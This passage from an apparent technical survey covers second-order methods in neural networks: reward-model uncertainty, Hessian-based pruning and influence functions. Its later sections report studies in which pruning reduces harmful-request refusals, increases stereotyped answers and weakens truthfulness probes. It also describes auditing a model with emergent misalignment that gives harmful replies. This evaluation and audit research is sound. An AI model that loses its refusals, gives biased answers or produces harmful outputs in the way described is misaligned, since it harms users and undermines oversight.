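where $\Lambda_i$ is the Laplace variance of the reward from model $i$. This leaves out the disagreement between the models. If five models each have a variance of 1, the formula gives 0.2 whether their scores are nearly identical or far apart. A penalty that also included the spread of the scores might work better.

*RewardUQ* compares the methods on a wider range of reward models, with up to 32 billion parameters. It trains each model on one of three preference datasets and evaluates it on a separate benchmark, RewardBench, so the test data differ moderately from the training data. Its ranking score rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones. A last-layer Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but it scored lower than an ensemble of 20 small networks when the models were trained on UltraFeedback, the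 dataset used to tune all the methods.

The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both use fixed features from a language model, and both did much better when that model had already been trained to predict preferences. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than methods that also adapt the earlier layers. One would expect this weakness, because both methods treat those layers as certain.

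The Laplace version in this comparison also simplifies the curvature. In the full formula, each preference pair has weight $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the first answer is better. This weight is at most ¼, but *RewardUQ* replaces it with 1 to reduce the computation needed for updates. Where the data dominate the prior, the resulting standard deviation is therefore at most half of what the full formula would give. The confidence bounds extend only half of this standard deviation to either side, compared with two standard deviations for the ensemble of small networks. These bounds can still rank answers by uncertainty, but they don't match the intervals that the Laplace Gaussian would imply.

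## Removing weights with second-order pruning

Second-order pruning uses the inverse Hessian, which also sets the error bars in the Laplace approximation, to help determine which weights to delete and how to adjust the rest. Researchers can check the predicted change in loss directly by deleting the weights and measuring the loss, but the pruned model may behave differently even if its loss is similar.

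### Two classic rules

Le Cun and colleagues' Optimal Brain Damage ranks weights by the saliency $\tfrac12h_{kk}\theta_k^2$, the predicted increase in loss from deleting weight $k$ and leaving the other weights unchanged.

*Optimal Brain Surgeon*, the method of Hassibi and Stork, also moves the remaining weights to make up for the deletion. With the gradient assumed to be zero, the aim is to find the step $\delta$ with the smallest $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ among all steps that set weight $q$ to zero, so that $\delta_q=-\theta_q$. At the best such step, the quadratic must be level along every weight that is free to move, so the vector $H\delta$ can be nonzero only in entry $q$. This means that $H\delta=-\nu e_q$, where $e_q$ is 1 in entry $q$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\nu$ is a number still to be found. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives $\delta=-\nu H^{-1}e_q$. Entry $q$ of this vector has to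 equal $-\theta_q$, which requires $\nu=\theta_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The step and its predicted cost are therefore

$$\delta=-\frac{\theta_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad s_q=\frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Under the Laplace approximation, $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is the variance of weight $q$, so deleting a weight raises the loss only slightly if zero lies within its error bars. If $H$ is diagonal, the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. If all the curvatures are also equal, the method deletes the smallest weights first, which is *magnitude pruning*, the usual baseline.

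### Both rules in the two-weight network

In the two-weight network, with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting $b$ at $a=b=1$ will raise the loss by 0.5. The output falls to 0, so the loss does rise by exactly that amount. The prediction is exact despite the large step because, with $a$ fixed, the output is linear in $b$, so the loss is a parabola in $b$.

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs $H^{-1}$, which doesn't exist here, but we can minimise the quadratic $\tfrac12(\delta_a+\delta_b)^2$ directly. Removing $b$ means $\delta_b=-1$, and the best choice is then $\delta_a=1$, so $a$ moves to 2 and the predicted loss is zero. The true output is $2\times0=0$, so the true loss is 0.5. A damping constant of 0.01 hardly changes the prediction: $a$ moves to 1.99 and the predicted rise is 0.01. Retraining can't reduce the loss, because with $b$ removed the output is zero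 for every value of $a$.

The second derivatives don't contain enough information to avoid this mistake. Suppose another network adds its weights, with output $a+b$, target 2 and loss $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$. At $a=b=1$ it has the same loss, gradient and Hessian as the first network, but in this network moving $a$ to 2 fully compensates for deleting $b$.

| Change from (1, 1) | Quadratic model | Actual loss, output $ab$ | Actual loss, output $a+b$ |
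|---|---|---|---|
| Delete $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete $b$, move $a$ to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delete both | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

### Large steps and interacting deletions

Practical pruning deletes a large share of the weights. If a layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, removing the smallest half by magnitude moves the weight vector by 27 percent of its length, while removing a random half moves it by 71 percent.

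The effect of deleting one weight also depends on which others are deleted. In the network with output $a+b$, either weight can compensate if the other is deleted, so Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts almost no increase in loss from deleting $a$ alone or $b$ alone. The two predictions add up to almost zero, but deleting both weights raises the loss to 2. Optimal Brain Damage predicts an increase of 0.5 for each weight, and the total of 1 is also too low.

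An exact method would consider the joint effect of every possible set of deletions. *The Iterative Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Wu, Modoranu et al., 2024) notes that finding the best set is NP-hard even when the loss is quadratic, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large networks. *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) uses a common shortcut, which is to rank the weights by their individual saliencies, delete the lowest and add up the individual adjustments.

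Van der Ouderaa and colleagues also choose weights by their individual saliencies, but compute one joint adjustment for all the weights they delete. They measured the benefit by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a perplexity of 5.1 before pruning. After they removed half its weights in whole rows and columns, perplexity was 46.6 with no adjustment, 25.6 with a separate adjustment for each row or column, and 15.4 with the joint adjustment.

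### Smaller steps and the gradient term

Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, tested how far one can trust such predictions. They pruned three image classifiers using four rules: magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, a linear rule with saliency $|g_k\theta_k|$, and a quadratic rule that keeps the gradient term,

$$s_k=\left|-g_k\theta_k+\tfrac12h_{kk}\theta_k^2\right|,$$

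with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The gradient term can matter a great deal. In the two-weight network at $a=b=1.1$, deleting $b$ raises the loss by 0.48. Optimal Brain Damage predicts 0.73, while the rule with the gradient term gives exactly the right answer.

Deleting everything in one step went badly. Optimal Brain Damage diverged in all five runs on at least one of the networks unless the researchers split the pruning into several steps or penalised the deletion of large weights. Recomputing the saliencies between steps reduced the damage dramatically, even without retraining. With 140 steps, the smallest rises in training loss were:

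| Network and data | Weights removed | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 98.85% | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 2.23 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

Uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so even the best of these results are poor. At such high sparsity, 140 steps may still be too few. If each step deletes the same share of the remaining weights, that share is about 2.2 percent, and the first step removes more than 200,000 of VGG11's 9.7 million weights. Schedules that deleted the same number of weights each time needed roughly ten times as many steps to do as well as schedules of this type.

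The linear rule came close to the quadratic one, so most of the improvement over Optimal Brain Damage came from the gradient. The gradient matters because the first deletions move the network away from its minimum. Le Cun and colleagues retrained after each round of deletions, which brings the network back to a minimum, as their rule requires. Optimal Brain Damage might therefore have done better with this retraining.

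Laurent and colleagues then retrained the pruned networks and found that a smaller rise in loss after pruning did not reliably lead to a better final result. The rank correlation between the rise in loss after pruning and the rise in validation error after retraining was 0.67 for the small network, but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for ResNet-18. For the two larger networks, one pass through the training data erased the quadratic rule's advantage over magnitude pruning. All four rules ended within about half a percentage point of each other on every network. A good quadratic model therefore matters most when retraining is impractical, as it often is with large language models.

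### WoodFisher and WoodTaylor

To apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to modern networks, Singh and Alistarh replaced the Hessian with the *empirical Fisher matrix*. For each training example, one takes the gradient of the loss and multiplies it by its own transpose. The average of these products is the matrix. WoodFisher computes its inverse directly, without ever inverting a large matrix. It starts with the inverse of the damping term and then updates the inverse with one gradient $g_n$ at a time:

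$$F_{n}^{-1}=F_{n-1}^{-1}-\frac{F_{n-1}^{-1}g_n g_n^\top F_{n-1}^{-1}}{N+g_n^\top F_{n-1}^{-1}g_n}.$$

In small networks, the empirical Fisher matrix had a similar pattern to the Hessian but a different overall scale. The difference in scale is mostly harmless for Optimal Brain Surgeon, because doubling $H$ doubles every saliency and leaves the ranking and the adjustments unchanged. However, any error in the scale carries over to the predicted rise in loss.

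Singh and Alistarh compared predicted and actual losses along the pruning step, the most relevant direction for the ratio test. The two were close for three layers of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, each pruned by half. They did not run this comparison for the whole network at once.

ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights, so its curvature matrix had to be divided into blocks of 1,000 weights, ignoring the curvature between blocks. The estimate typically used 80 or 240 gradients, each averaged over 100 images. A sum of 240 gradient outer products has at most 240 nonzero eigenvalues, so in each block at least 760 of the 1,000 directions get all their estimated curvature from damping. Most directions that appear flat in this estimate may therefore appear so only because the sample is small.

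When WoodFisher pruned a network in a single step without retraining, it worked well at low sparsity and then failed abruptly. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was about 76.1 percent before pruning, 75.2 percent with 40 percent of the weights removed, 69.2 percent with 60 percent removed and 5.5 percent with 80 percent removed. Pruning in several steps and recomputing the inverse between them helped. Gradual pruning with retraining helped far more, and a similar network kept 76.8 percent accuracy with 80 percent of its weights removed. Magnitude pruning with the same retraining reached 76.6 percent, in line with what Laurent and colleagues found. WoodFisher's lead grew to 1.3 points when only 2 percent of the weights remained.

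WoodTaylor is a version of WoodFisher for non-converged models. It keeps the gradient term, which amounts to moving to the bottom of the quadratic first and applying Optimal Brain Surgeon from there:

$$\theta^+=\theta-H^{-1}g,\qquad s_q=\frac{(\theta_q^+)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}.$$

Singh and Alistarh tried WoodTaylor on a digit classifier after only two epochs of training. The pruned network was about 5 percent more accurate than the original until roughly 90 percent of the weights had been removed. The gain makes sense because the step $-H^{-1}g$ acts as further training. WoodTaylor therefore isn't designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, and safety tests of the original may be weak evidence about the pruned one. The scale of $H$ matters here too, because halving $H$ doubles the step.

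Wu and colleagues turned the same idea into an iterative procedure and showed that WoodFisher and WoodTaylor are special cases of it. Their proof that the procedure converges assumes that the curvature is above some positive constant in every direction. Typical neural networks have flat directions, so the proof doesn't cover them.

### Pruning language models one layer at a time

SparseGPT, a widely used method for language models, avoids the Taylor expansion by changing the objective. It prunes each layer so as to preserve that layer's own outputs on a sample of text, known as the calibration data. Let $w$ be the weights that produce one of the layer's outputs, and let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that the layer receives. Changing $w$ by $\delta$ produces a squared error of

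$$\|(w+\delta)^\top X-w^\top X\|^2=\delta^\top XX^\top\delta.$$

This expression is exactly quadratic, so large steps cause no approximation error. The gradient at the original weights is zero, whether or not the model has converged, because the error there is zero. The matrix $XX^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues. If it has a zero eigenvalue, moving the weights any distance along the corresponding eigenvector doesn't change the layer's outputs on the calibration text, though it may change them on other text.

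SparseGPT applies Optimal Brain Surgeon to this error. Wanda, another popular method, scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of the corresponding row of $X$. This is in effect Optimal Brain Damage with the layer's error in place of the training loss, because the square of Wanda's score is exactly the Optimal Brain Damage saliency for that error.

In the two-weight network, $a$ and $b$ belong to different layers, so a layer-wise method that deletes $b$ can't change $a$ to 2 and won't predict that the deletion causes no increase in loss.

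The approximation now lies in the link between a layer's error and the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and later layers multiply one by 10 and the other by 0.1. Equal errors in the two outputs count the same in the layer's objective, but their squared effects further on differ by a factor of 10,000. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues argue that ignoring this makes SparseGPT's picture of the loss inaccurate. Their method, LLM Surgeon, combines the matrix for a layer's inputs with another built from the gradients of the final loss with respect to the layer's outputs. It also prunes in several steps and removes more weights from layers where the predicted cost is lower. With half of the individual weights removed, the perplexities were:

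| Model | Original | SparseGPT | LLM Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 27.65 | 33.17 | 30.30 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 26.77 | 15.47 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 12.47 | 12.88 | 12.68 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 11.92 | 10.97 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5.12 | 6.51 | 6.08 |

LLM Surgeon was better in every case, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gradients. Gradient information alone is not enough. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues also tested a rule that used the same two matrices but removed all the chosen weights in one step, without adjusting the rest. On the model with 2.7 billion parameters, this rule gave a perplexity of 12.1 with 10 percent of the weights removed and about 130,000 with 20 percent removed. Magnitude pruning gave 13.2 at 20 percent.

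LLM Surgeon can correct for a leftover gradient by training the model further between pruning steps. This improved the smallest model but not the larger ones, possibly because the larger ones overfitted the small calibration set. The same training also improved the unpruned version of the smallest model, so part of the gain probably came from adapting to the test text.

*SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) applies the Surgeon formula to singular values instead of individual weights. A *singular value decomposition* writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each multiplied by a number called its singular value. Dropping some terms compresses the matrix, and *SVD-Surgeon* adjusts the remaining singular values to compensate, using gradients of the model's final loss. Like earlier methods, it treats the gradient as negligible, ignores curvature between layers and adds damping. It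 also multiplies the adjustment by a tuned factor to allow for errors in the estimated curvature.

SVD-Surgeon improved most on the method it builds on when compression was most aggressive. The 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 10.9 before compression. At 60 percent compression, its perplexity was 53.2 with the earlier method and 23.4 with SVD-Surgeon. At 80 percent, SVD-Surgeon lowered the perplexity from 6,778 to 280, but the model was still useless.

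### What a small change in average loss can hide

The training loss and the layer's error are both averages, so a serious change in rare cases can have almost no effect on them. Suppose some behaviour depends on one token in 10,000, and pruning raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss then rises by only 0.0005 and the perplexity by 0.05 percent.

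Rare inputs have little influence on the matrix $XX^\top$. A standard calibration set contains 128 passages of general web text, or about 260,000 tokens. If a behaviour never comes up in those passages, the curvature contains little or no information about the weights that behaviour needs. This problem would remain even if the quadratic model predicted the loss perfectly.

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, showed how much the choice of calibration text matters. They used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 77 to 37 percent with the standard web text as calibration data, but only to 55 percent with mathematics and science questions.

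Average loss also doesn't measure how a model divides probability among the tokens that did not come next. Suppose the actual next token in the text has a probability of 0.2 both before and after pruning, while the other 0.8 moves from tokens that begin a refusal to tokens that begin a compliant answer. The cross-entropy on the actual token stays the same, but the model now usually complies where it used to refuse. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* would show this change because it compares the probabilities of all tokens before and after pruning.

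Laurent and colleagues point out that Optimal Brain Damage already approximates this divergence when it uses the Gauss-Newton matrix and drops the gradient. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when the model is unchanged, so its gradient there is zero even if training stopped early. Dropping the gradient is therefore correct for preserving the model's predictions, although it is wrong for predicting the loss. The formula still averages over the calibration text, so it makes sense to measure the divergence directly on prompts that matter for safety.

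### Safety evaluations of pruned models

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found a large change in behaviour behind a small change in perplexity. They gave three chat models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups. None of the questions contained enough information to answer, so the right choice was always "unknown". After Wanda removed half of the weights, the results were:

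| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Stereotyped answers before | Stereotyped answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 8.94 | 13.10 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.37 | 4.52 | 28.2% | 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | 4.44 | 5.66 | 14.9% | 14.4% |

Mistral had by far the smallest rise in perplexity and the only large rise in stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times, and the pruned version gave at least one stereotyped answer on 41 percent of the questions where the original Mistral had given none. Magnitude pruning raised Mistral's perplexity more than Wanda did, to 6.29, but produced fewer stereotyped answers in all five question categories. At least in this model, the method that preserved the loss better was worse at preserving this behaviour.

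Rath and Maliakkal also report that many new stereotyped answers appeared in all three models when Wanda removed 70 percent of the weights. That result is harder to interpret because Gemma's answers were then split almost evenly among the three options, as one would expect from guessing. Mistral's 51.9 percent with half its weights removed is better evidence of bias, since guessing would give only 33 percent.

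Von Rad and colleagues tested refusals of harmful requests, along with many other properties. They removed half of the weights either freely or in a *2:4 pattern*, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights so that graphics chips can skip them. The table gives each model's score on knowledge tests, relative to the original, and its score for refusing misuse:

| Pruning method | Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B, refusal |
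|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| SparseGPT, free choice | 85.5 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 81.9 |
| Wanda, free choice | 83.7 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

Refusals fell in every pruned model. In Llama, the pruning methods that preserved more knowledge also preserved more refusals, but in Qwen, SparseGPT preserved more knowledge than Wanda and fewer refusals.

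Much of this doesn't show up in the overall safety score. For Llama pruned with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, the overall score was 99 percent of the original model's, even though the refusal score had dropped from 87.0 to 68.3. The overall score also rises when a model answers harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and the pruned model did better on that test. A general tendency to refuse less often could explain both changes.

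Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between general performance and overall safety ($-0.04$). A third of the safety score comes from a test of resistance to manipulative prompts, which weakens this evidence because the test's automatic judge was right on only 8 of the 13 answers that people checked. The judge for the misuse test was right on all 13 that they checked.

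Pruning can also weaken the tools for monitoring a model. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a statement is true. On the original Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a simple probe was right 90 percent of the time. After Wanda removed half of the weights, a probe trained on the pruned model was right 78 percent of the time. Perplexity rose from 8.3 to 12.0, so in this case the rise in loss was a warning sign.

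Fu and colleagues recovered part of the difference by deleting fewer weights in layers that separate true from false statements well and in layers with unusually high weight scores. This raised the probe's accuracy to 81 percent at almost the same perplexity. Adding text about common misconceptions to the calibration data helped in some cases and hurt in others, so including examples of the relevant behaviour in the calibration data isn't a dependable fix. These experiments measure whether a probe can detect falsehoods, not how often the pruned model produces them.

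Behaviour can change suddenly as sparsity increases. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp shift in refusals between 30 and 50 percent sparsity under Wanda. It also separates real refusals from incoherent output, which matters because a damaged model can appear safe by failing to produce a usable answer. In the bias experiment, the share of questions to which Gemma gave new stereotyped answers rose from 1.3 percent at 50 percent sparsity to 59 percent at 70 percent. A safety test at one sparsity therefore can't replace a test of the version that people will use.

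*Quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits, usually changes the weights less than deletion does. The quantization method GPTQ uses the Surgeon formula to compensate for rounding. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, Llama kept nearly all of its knowledge score after GPTQ, and its refusal score rose slightly to 88.7. GPTQ also roughly halved the memory needed to run the model, while pruning saved none in their setup. However, the model's fairness score fell to 77 percent of the original's, so a quantized model needs its own safety tests too.

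## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data with influence functions

One can check a pruning method's prediction by deleting the weights and measuring the loss. Influence functions are much harder to check, because the direct test is to retrain the model without the document whose influence was estimated. Errors from the quadratic approximation can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

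Influence functions are typically used in an audit, to find which training examples led a model to produce a worrying output. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), for example, the output is a harmful reply from a model with *emergent misalignment*, which is bad behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow set of bad examples in the fine-tuning data. Auditors rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the output, then read, remove or rewrite the highest-ranked ones.

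### Deriving the formula

Let $L$ be the average training loss and $L_z$ the loss on one example $z$. If the weight of $z$ in the average goes up by $\epsilon$, the new stationary points are the solutions of

$$F(\theta,\epsilon)=\nabla L(\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L_z(\theta)=0.$$

Suppose the trained weights $\theta^*$ solve this equation at $\epsilon=0$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $\theta$ is then the Hessian $H$. If $H$ has an inverse, the *implicit function theorem* guarantees that for every small $\epsilon$ the equation has exactly one solution $\theta(\epsilon)$ close to $\theta^*$, and that this solution moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating $F(\theta(\epsilon),\epsilon)=0$ at $\epsilon=0$ gives

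$$H\,\theta'(0)+\nabla L_z(\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'(0)=-H^{-1}\nabla L_z(\theta^*).$$

Multiplying by $\nabla f^\top$, where $f$ is again the quantity that one wants to explain, gives the influence $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_z$.

The derivation starts from a zero gradient, which assumes that training has converged, and it inverts $H$, which assumes that $H$ has no zero eigenvalues. Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem only guarantees a solution near $\theta^*$, and retraining may end up somewhere else. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) rules this out by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, so that every training run that converges reaches the same minimum.

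Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, proved that the formula doesn't need convexity or a zero gradient, as long as $H$ has an inverse. If the model has not converged, $\theta(\epsilon)$ is the nearby point at which the gradient keeps its old value. The formula therefore has a meaning for non-converged models, but further training would not stop at this point. Koh and Liang add that, close to a minimum, the leftover gradient shifts the estimate by roughly the same amount for every example. The ranking of the examples should therefore be more reliable than the size of each effect.

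### What damping does in each direction

Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the components of $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L_z$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, and $\mu$ the damping constant. The damped influence is

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\sum_i\frac{p_i\,q_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}.$$

With $p_i=q_i=1$, the sizes of the contributions are:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution with damping 0.01 | Contribution with damping 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
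| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 909 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

The steep direction hardly matters, and the damping constant almost entirely determines the other two contributions. Damping can also change which document ranks first. Suppose document A has a gradient component of 20 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1, document B has a component of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001, and the query has a component of 1 along both. With damping of 0.01, A scores 182 and B scores 99. With damping of 0.001, A scores 198 and B scores 909. An auditor should therefore compute the ranking with several damping constants and be wary of documents whose rank changes a lot.

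Damping can also hide the influence of rare documents. Suppose only one of a million training documents affects the model along some direction, and that document's loss has a curvature of 1 in that direction. The Hessian of the average loss then has an eigenvalue of 0.000001. If the gradients of $f$ and of the document's loss both have a component of 1 along this direction, the undamped formula predicts that removing the document changes $f$ by 1. With damping of 0.01, it predicts a change of only 0.0001. The auditor may be looking for such a document, one that the model memorised without support from others.

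Damping doesn't always make the exact Hessian usable either. In an image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues trained, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while their damping constants were around 0.0001. Damping above 5 would remove the negative eigenvalues, but it would also outweigh most of the curvature. They suggest keeping only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and holding the weights fixed in all other directions. Keeping only the steep direction in the table gives a total influence of 0.1, compared with 199 under damping of 0.01. The totals differ because damping lets the weights move a long way along flat directions, which the other method prevents.

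### The dispute over retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its assumptions hold. For a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes after retraining. They then created a fault to trace by taking the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removing 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and a model trained on these records to predict readmission was wrong about many children in the test set. When they computed influences for one of these errors, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Looking at the model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

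They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not converged. Another 500,000 training steps would have lowered its loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They picked the 100 training images with the most predicted influence on a misclassified test image. For each one, they removed only that image and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. The result is encouraging, but the network was tiny, the test covered only the most influential images, and no run started from scratch.

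Another experiment used a classifier trained with the hinge loss, which has a kink like ReLU's. The formula greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples, because the second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to the kink. Replacing the hinge with a very similar smooth curve only for the influence calculation raised the correlation to 0.95.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar tests on larger networks. They took the 40 most influential training images for a given test image, removed each in turn, and continued training from the existing weights. The correlations between predicted and actual changes in loss, for networks trained with weight decay, were:

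| Network | Digits, test image with highest loss | Digits, test image with median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The results for the small network reproduced Koh and Liang's success, but even these were poor for training images with little predicted influence. Weight decay also raised the rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.97 in a very small network trained to classify iris flowers, for which Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian. However, some of the CIFAR-10 networks did better without weight decay.

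On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining was part of the problem, because the original model had not converged. Its gradient norm was about 20, and when Basu and colleagues trained it for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large probably hides the effect of leaving out a single image.

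In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the iris experiment 50 times. Basu and colleagues had reported that the estimates got worse as the network became deeper or wider, but Epifano and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of either. They concluded that the fragility may lie in the methods used to test influence functions. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence for that layer alone. With the other layers frozen, the problem is convex, so depth should matter less.

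They also criticised rank correlation, giving an example in which poor estimates still scored about 0.85. This is a good reason to distrust high scores, but it doesn't explain low ones. In their own tests on larger networks, the estimates did well only for a small fully connected network. These results cast doubt on the claim that size alone causes the failure, but the estimates still match retraining poorly in larger networks.

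### Five gaps between retraining and the formula

Bae and colleagues asked where the mismatch comes from. They turned retraining into the influence formula in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs:

| Procedure | What changes from the row above | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | Train from the original random weights without the example | |
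| Warm-start retraining | Start from the trained weights | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | Add a penalty on distance from the trained weights | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Replace the training loss with a penalty on changed predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | Treat the network as linear and the loss as quadratic | Linearisation error |
| Computed influence | Solve the equations approximately | Solver error |

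The warm-start gap exists because a neural network has many minima. In the two-weight network, every point with $ab=1$ fits the data, and the starting weights determine which of these points training reaches. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as the distance penalty. The non-convergence gap comes from the extra training, because if the original model stopped early, a retrained model also improves on all the other examples, whether or not $z$ is removed.

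### The proximal Bregman response function

The *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) leaves out the extra training by changing the objective so that the trained weights are already its minimum. It is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^*)-\epsilon L_z(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2,$$

with $\epsilon=1/N$ for removing $z$. The term $D_i$ is a *Bregman divergence*, the amount by which the loss at the new output on example $i$ exceeds the tangent to the loss at the old output. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, the same quantity that can reveal changed behaviour in a pruned model.

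Both $D_i$ and the distance penalty are zero at $\theta^*$ and never negative, so $\theta^*$ minimises the objective at $\epsilon=0$ even if training stopped early. The matrix of second derivatives there is $G+\mu I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This sum is invertible if the loss is convex in the network's outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that the implicit function theorem then applies to any network with smooth outputs, converged or not. The weights move at the rate $(G+\mu I)^{-1}\nabla L_z$ as $z$ is down-weighted. This is the repaired formula already in use, with a new interpretation.

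The two-weight network shows the difference. Suppose that it has 100 training examples, all with input 1, whose targets average 1, and that training stopped at $a=b=1.1$, where the output is 1.21. Now remove one example with target 2:

| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Retraining to convergence, compared with the current model | −0.220 |
| Retraining to convergence, compared with converged training on all 100 examples | −0.0101 |
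| PBRF with very light damping | −0.0080 |
| Influence function with very light damping | −0.0079 |

Almost all of the first change comes from training longer. The influence function is very close to the PBRF, and both are about a fifth smaller than the effect of the removal at convergence, because they use the model's current error on the example.

### How well influence functions match the PBRF

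Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset and then deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. Cold-start retraining used the same initial weights as the original run. The other objectives started from the trained weights and ran for half as many epochs as the original training. The tasks included regression, image classification, image reconstruction and a two-layer Transformer trained on news text.

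In logistic regression, all five differences were small. In the neural networks, the first three were the largest, and for most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. For the Transformer, which trained for only 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest of all. On handwritten digits, the correlations between the influence estimates and the changes in test loss were:

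| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF | PBRF, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

If each correlation was computed from 20 deletions, values between about −0.4 and 0.4 are hard to distinguish from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be due to chance. LeNet's lower rank correlation suggests that a few large effects account for much of its 0.93 and that the ranking of the other examples is less reliable.

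The low warm-start correlations seem to contradict the results of Koh and Liang, who also retrained from the existing weights. The choice of examples may explain much of the discrepancy. Koh and Liang removed the 100 most influential images, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones, whose effects are mostly small. Basu and colleagues saw the same contrast between influential and random examples within one network.

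Bae and colleagues also varied the setup for the fully connected network. Longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. More damping lowered the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. An influence function can therefore match the PBRF better simply because heavier damping keeps the PBRF closer to the original model.

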